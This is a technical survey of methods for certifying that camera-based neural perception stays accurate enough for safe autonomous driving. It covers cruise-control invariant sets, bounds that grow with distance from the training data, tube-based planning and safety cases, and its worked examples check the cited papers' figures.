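Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so 99.9 percent confidence allows an average of up to 36 false certificates an hour. Lowering the allowed error probability to one in a billion per frame reduces the average to at most one false certificate in about 28,000 hours of driving. The largest radius that 1,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5 drops only from 1.23 to 1.02.

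## From bounded perception error to safe driving over time

Suppose certificates for 500 recorded frames guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the steering by more than half a degree. The car can still leave its lane. A small steering error Δδ, in radians, that lasts for T seconds moves the car sideways by about

v²T²Δδ / (2ℓ),

where v is the speed and ℓ the wheelbase. At 20 miles per hour with a wheelbase of 3 metres, half a degree moves the car 0.46 metres in two seconds and 1.9 metres in four.

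A steering network would normally react to the drift and steer back. But once the car has drifted, its camera records images outside the 500 certified frames. The next error depends on the new image, which depends on all the earlier errors. A claim about a whole drive therefore requires a model of how the car moves and an error bound for every image the camera might record.

High average accuracy in perception is not enough to keep a system safe over time. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) describes an unstable system whose position estimate is correct throughout a range except at one point, so the average error in that range is zero. Yet a route can pass through that point, where the wrong estimate lets the system reach the edge of the range. At the edge the estimate is useless, and the system moves away without limit.

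### Cruise control with a certified distance estimate

Wang and colleagues derived a claim about driving from a bound on a camera network. In a simulator, a car follows another vehicle and estimates the distance to it from colour images of 24 by 48 pixels. The network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained on 100,000 images. The car is safe while the distance d is between 0.5 and 1.9 and its speed v is between 0.1 and 0.7. The lead vehicle's speed varies between 0.2 and 0.6. The published distances and speeds have no units.

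Every tenth of a second, the controller sets the acceleration to

0.3617 · (estimated distance − 1.2) − 0.8582 · (v − 0.4).

The car therefore speeds up when the gap looks too large. If the network always overestimates the distance by 0.13, the car settles 0.13 closer to the lead vehicle than it should.

The distance error has two parts. The first is the network's error on clean images, which was at most 0.0730 in the data set. The second is the further change that a perturbation can cause. For a budget of 2/255 per pixel value, the twin-network method certified that this change is at most 0.0568. This second bound is global, so it covers images that the car has not yet recorded. Adding the two parts limits the total error to 0.1298.

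To find out how much error the controller tolerates, Wang and colleagues looked for an invariant set, which is a set of safe combinations of distance and speed that the car cannot leave under any allowed error or lead vehicle speed. They found that the car stays safe forever if the distance error never exceeds 0.14. Since 0.1298 is smaller, the check succeeds.

The printed equation of motion must contain a misprint, because it makes the lead vehicle's speed affect the distance ten times as much as it should over a time step of 0.1 seconds. With the correct value, we can add up the worst effects of all past disturbances. If the lead vehicle stays at its lowest speed, the gap settles at 0.73. A constant overestimate of 0.1298 reduces this to 0.60. The worst sequence of errors and speed changes, timed so that each adds to the effect of the last, reduces it to about 0.51, just above the limit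 of 0.5. By this calculation, the largest tolerable error is about 0.133, slightly less than the published 0.14, but the cruise control still passes.

Wang and colleagues also ran more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacked images. The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, up or down depending on the gradient. The limits for the larger budgets below come from splitting the perturbation into steps of at most 2/255 and adding 0.0568 for each step.

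| Budget | Limit on distance error | Distance error in simulation | Safety in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.130 | Never above 0.14 | Always safe |
| 5/255 | 0.243 | Sometimes above 0.14 | Always safe |
| 10/255 | 0.357 | | About 17% of runs became unsafe |

At a perturbation of 5/255, the proof failed but the simulated car stayed safe. An error above 0.14 is dangerous only if it lasts long enough and comes at a bad moment, and this attack is not timed for such moments.

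The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 0.0730, because it is a measurement and not a bound. It is also the larger of the two error terms. If the network misjudged the distance by 0.09 on a clean image outside the data set, the total error could reach 0.147, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Staying near the training data

A network's accuracy on clean images usually falls as the car moves away from where the training images were taken. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) derive an error bound that grows with that distance, then design a controller that keeps the car close enough for the bound to remain useful.

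Let x be the car's state, such as its position and velocity, and let e(x) be the error in the position that the network estimates from the image at x. The argument uses five numbers:

- R₀, the largest error at a training state.
- S, a limit on how fast the error can change per unit of distance from a training state.
- r, the distance up to which S is valid.
- D, how far the car would stray from the training states if every estimate were perfect.
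- Φ, the largest deviation that a sequence of estimation errors can cause if none of them exceeds 1.

At a distance ρ from the training data, the error is at most R₀ + Sρ. In the other direction, if no error so far has exceeded E, the car is at most D + ΦE from the training data. Now choose ρ so that the two limits agree:

ρ = D + Φ(R₀ + Sρ), which gives ρ = (D + ΦR₀) / (1 − SΦ).

If the car has stayed within ρ up to now, every error so far has been at most R₀ + Sρ, so the next state is also within ρ. The car therefore never leaves this region. The argument requires SΦ < 1 and ρ ≤ r.

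Suppose R₀ is 0.05 metres, S is 0.2, Φ is 2, D is 0.3 metres and r is 1 metre. Then ρ is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67 metres, and the position error never exceeds 0.18 metres. With S = 0.4, ρ would be 2 metres, beyond the range where S is valid. With S = 0.5 there is no limit, because each error can cause a deviation that leads to an equally large new error.

The published formula for the error bound has D where the proof gives S · D. This makes the bound too large when S is below 1, which is harmless, but too small when S is above 1.

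S is a Lipschitz-type constant that measures how the error changes when the car moves, whereas the encoder's constant measures how the features change when the pixels do. Multiplying the network's Lipschitz constant by the rate at which the image changes per metre does not give a useful S. Even a perfect network has to change its estimate by 1 metre when the car moves 1 metre, so this product is at least 1. Bounding the estimate and the true position separately then gives a value of at least 2 for S, although the true value for a perfect network is 0.

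The Lipschitz constant from pixels to the estimate, L, is useful for perturbations that do not come from the car's motion. A pixel change of size ε adds at most L · ε to the error, so we can replace R₀ with R₀ + L · ε. In the example, this gives

ρ = (0.3 + 2 · (0.05 + L · ε)) / 0.6.

The region stays within r as long as L · ε is at most 0.1 metres. With L = 5, the car could tolerate any perturbation of norm up to 0.02 in every frame of the drive.

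Making the controller less sensitive to errors reduces Φ, but it then follows its route less closely, which increases D. Dean and colleagues therefore include the condition on ρ in the optimisation that designs the controller. They also construct systems that become unstable when a controller violates this condition, so it is not always overcautious.

The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA on 800-by-600-pixel dashboard images, using a simple linear model of the vehicle's motion. One of the position estimators was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the condition kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers let it drift away until the position estimates failed.

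In practice, Dean and colleagues estimate S by measuring the error at many states around each training state and taking the steepest slope they find. They prove how much to add for the gaps between samples, but the amount depends on the Lipschitz constant of the error itself, which also has to be known. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With ten steps per dimension, four dimensions require 10,000 samples around each training state. In the follow-up by Dean and Recht, with a camera that measures two coordinates, halving the bound on how far the controller falls short of optimal takes 64 times as many images.

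### Planning a route from images

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) extends this kind of argument to nonlinear vehicles that must plan their own paths around obstacles. In its car example, a network estimates position and heading from a 48-by-48-pixel image with colour and depth. A program called an observer combines these estimates with a model of the car's motion to work out the full state, including speed.

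The controller pulls the car towards the planned route, and the observer pulls the estimate towards the true state. Let d_c be the distance between the car and the plan, and d_e the distance between the estimate and the true state, both in a suitably weighted norm. With the published values for the car, the two change over time according to

d_c′ ≤ −2.5 · d_c + 3.28 · d_e + a,
d_e′ ≤ −0.6 · d_e + b,

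where a and b limit the disturbances. The number 3.28 is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much a wrong estimate can disturb the control. If b stays constant, d_e approaches at most b / 0.6, or 1.67b. If a is zero, d_c then approaches at most 3.28 × 1.67b / 2.5, or about 2.2b. Solving the inequalities over time gives a tube around the planned route that the car cannot leave.

The perception error enters through b and has two parts. The first is the network's Lipschitz constant, 0.05, times the size of the sensor noise, assumed to be 0.25, which gives 0.0125. This part covers only noise in the depth values. Noise of that size, spread evenly over all 2,304 values, changes each by about 0.005. The second part is the network's error on noiseless images, which is extended from the training data to the rest of the tube using another Lipschitz constant, 0.024.

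The planner builds a route from short pieces, accepting a piece only if its tube avoids all obstacles and stays where the network, controller and observer are reliable. In 150 simulated trials, the car always stayed inside its tube. The car left its tube in 90 of 150 trials when Chou and colleagues let the planner leave the reliable region, and in 60 when the planner assumed perfect state estimates.

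The theorem guarantees safety only if its three Lipschitz constants are large enough, and all three are estimated from samples. Chou and colleagues fit an extreme value distribution to the steepest slopes in their samples and choose a value that should exceed the true constant with a given probability. That probability is correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples. A proven upper bound computed from the weights could replace the 0.05 estimate but not the 0.024 estimate, which also depends on how the scene produces images.

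### Error bounds fitted to data

More recent work often does not try to prove the perception error bound. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) reduce images to a few numbers with a large pretrained network, then fit a curve that lies above nearly all the errors in a calibration set. They mention Lipschitz bounds and network verifiers as rigorous alternatives but say these are often too conservative.

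For a simulated car seen from above, the fitted bound held at 91.4 percent of 500 test states after calibration with 50 samples, and at 99 percent with 500 samples. The car reached its goal in 98.5 percent of runs and violated a constraint in 1.6 percent. If a bound fails independently at 1 percent of steps, about a quarter of 30-step runs contain at least one failure, so most failures here probably did no harm. The controller also drove a small robot through an office three times, and the robot stayed inside the computed tubes each time.

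Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, show what happens when the bound fails more often. They use a perception contract, which assigns a set of readings to each true state. The set must contain every reading the perception system can produce in that state, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe whichever reading in the set it receives. Wang and colleagues' limit of 0.1298 is a simple contract of this kind.

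While the car drives, the program computes the set of states that could have produced a reading and acts as if the riskiest one were the true state. Miao and colleagues tested this on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, using standard networks to detect lanes and vehicles. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure when the networks were used. Acting on the riskiest state prevented this in 33 of the 45. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the computed set. The program had learned these sets from data, and on test data they contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time.

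Another approach models the camera in the proof as a function from the vehicle's state to the image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build this function from geometric transformations, so that a verifier can bound all the states the vehicle may reach. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead uses a learned image generator and divides the possible states into cells. A wide cell produces many different images, which loosens the bound on the control action, so the method splits such cells further. The proof applies only to the modelled camera, so someone still has to compare its images with the real camera's.

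### Steering around a whole lap

The steering networks of Ghalan and colleagues have no separate position estimate, so the invariant-set argument does not apply directly. Ghalan and colleagues instead bound the steering change at many positions along a road and compare the average with what the car can tolerate. The disturbances are the blends described earlier, which range from a clear image to one with fog, night or low sun.

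The tolerance comes from the formula for sideways drift at the start of this section. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 2.164 metres wide has 0.668 metres of room on each side. At 20 miles per hour, a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up that room in 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds so that the tolerance would match the steering bias at which simulated cars began to leave their lane on a highway, then used the same value on a city road. Because they fitted the value to the highway drives, agreement between proofs and drives is weaker evidence on the highway than on the city road. However, the highway results stay the same for any value within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end.

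At each position, bound propagation gives a range for the difference in steering between the blended and clear images. The program averages these ranges over the lap, letting the disturbance's strength vary freely between positions. If the average cannot exceed 0.84 degrees in either direction, the network is certified for that disturbance.

On each road, one network was trained only in clear weather and the other in all four conditions. Each network drove three laps per condition. The table gives the result of the drives, then the result of the proof.

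| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear weather only | In lane, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Highway, all conditions | In lane, certified | In lane, certified | In lane, certified |
| City, clear weather only | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| City, all conditions | In lane, refused | In lane, refused | In lane, certified |

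All five certified cases stayed in their lane. Of the seven refused cases, five left their lane. The other two are the fog and night cases discussed earlier, where the disturbance exceeds the tolerance only if it varies along the road.

As with low sun, fog of intermediate strength affected the city network trained in clear weather the most. The average steering shift was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 times at 41 percent strength, so testing only the full-strength images would have passed a network that left its lane on every lap.

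A certified average does not by itself prove that the car stays in its lane. The city lap has 133 positions, spaced 1.6 seconds of driving apart. An error of five times the tolerance that lasted from one position to the next would move the car about 2.5 metres sideways, but it would add less than 4 percent of the tolerance to the lap average. Errors to the left on one half of the lap could also cancel errors to the right on the other half in the average. Ghalan and colleagues first tried the worst single position instead, but this rejected networks that drove well. Averaging over stretches of about two seconds, with positions much closer together, would match the drift formula better.

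The proof also measures steering changes relative to the network's own output in clear weather, and the tolerance assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane. On the city road, the networks already strayed by up to 1.37 of the available 2.19 feet in clear weather. In the one certified city case, the car's largest deviation was the full 2.19 feet.

### Why a narrow family gives tighter bounds

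These networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, and the largest is about the size of PilotNet. Bounds for networks of this size are usually loose, but these were tight enough because each image depends on only one unknown, the strength of the disturbance.

Suppose a linear steering model takes 7,056 pixel values, the input size of the highway networks. Half of its weights are 0.01 degrees per unit of brightness and the other half are −0.01. If fog brightens every pixel by the same amount, up to 0.2, the effects cancel and the steering does not change. A maximum-norm budget of 0.2 contains all these foggy images, but it also allows an image in which the pixels with positive weights become brighter and the others darker. The steering can then change by 7,056 × 0.01 × 0.2, or about 14 degrees. Both results are exact, but the 14-degree change requires an image that fog cannot produce.

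A small family is also easier to split. Ghalan and colleagues settled on 16 pieces, which require 16 calculations per position, whereas just halving the range of every pixel value in a norm ball would create 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ pieces.

The drawback is a narrower claim. A certificate for fog does not cover a sticker on a road sign, fog combined with low sun, or fog that is thicker on one side of the road.

### The place of such proofs in a safety case

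A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Test drives alone can hardly supply enough evidence about rare events. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that showing a rate better than one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres would take about 6.6 billion test kilometres. A proof adds evidence about conditions between those tested, and testers can use it to focus on the strengths and places where the bound fails. Ghalan and colleagues describe their proofs as one possible part of a safety case, not a substitute for one.

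The proofs in this section depend on assumptions that need support from elsewhere:

| Assumption | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | Distance error of at most 0.0730 | Fresh test data from the intended roads |
| How fast the error grows away from the data | S, or the constant 0.024 | Dense sampling, with an allowance for gaps |
| Vehicle motion | Constant speed, known wheelbase, no delay | Track tests with different loads and road surfaces |
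| Behaviour of others | Lead vehicle's speed between 0.2 and 0.6 | Traffic data, and a safe response outside the range |
| Kinds of disturbance | Fog as a blend of two images | Comparison with real camera images |

Some of these assumptions may hold during development and fail later. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that a guarantee based on fixed error bounds may not hold when conditions on the road differ from those in the data. They combine the proof with a statistical check of its perception model, so the final safety probability reflects how well the model fits the new conditions.

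*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes similar problems in aviation. Conventional certification traces every line of code to a written requirement, which is impossible for learned weights. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look, so the training images have to serve as part of the specification. Engineers must then show that these images represent the intended operating conditions, which a robustness proof cannot do. If the training data contains no roads with temporary yellow markings, a certified network may still follow the old white ones.
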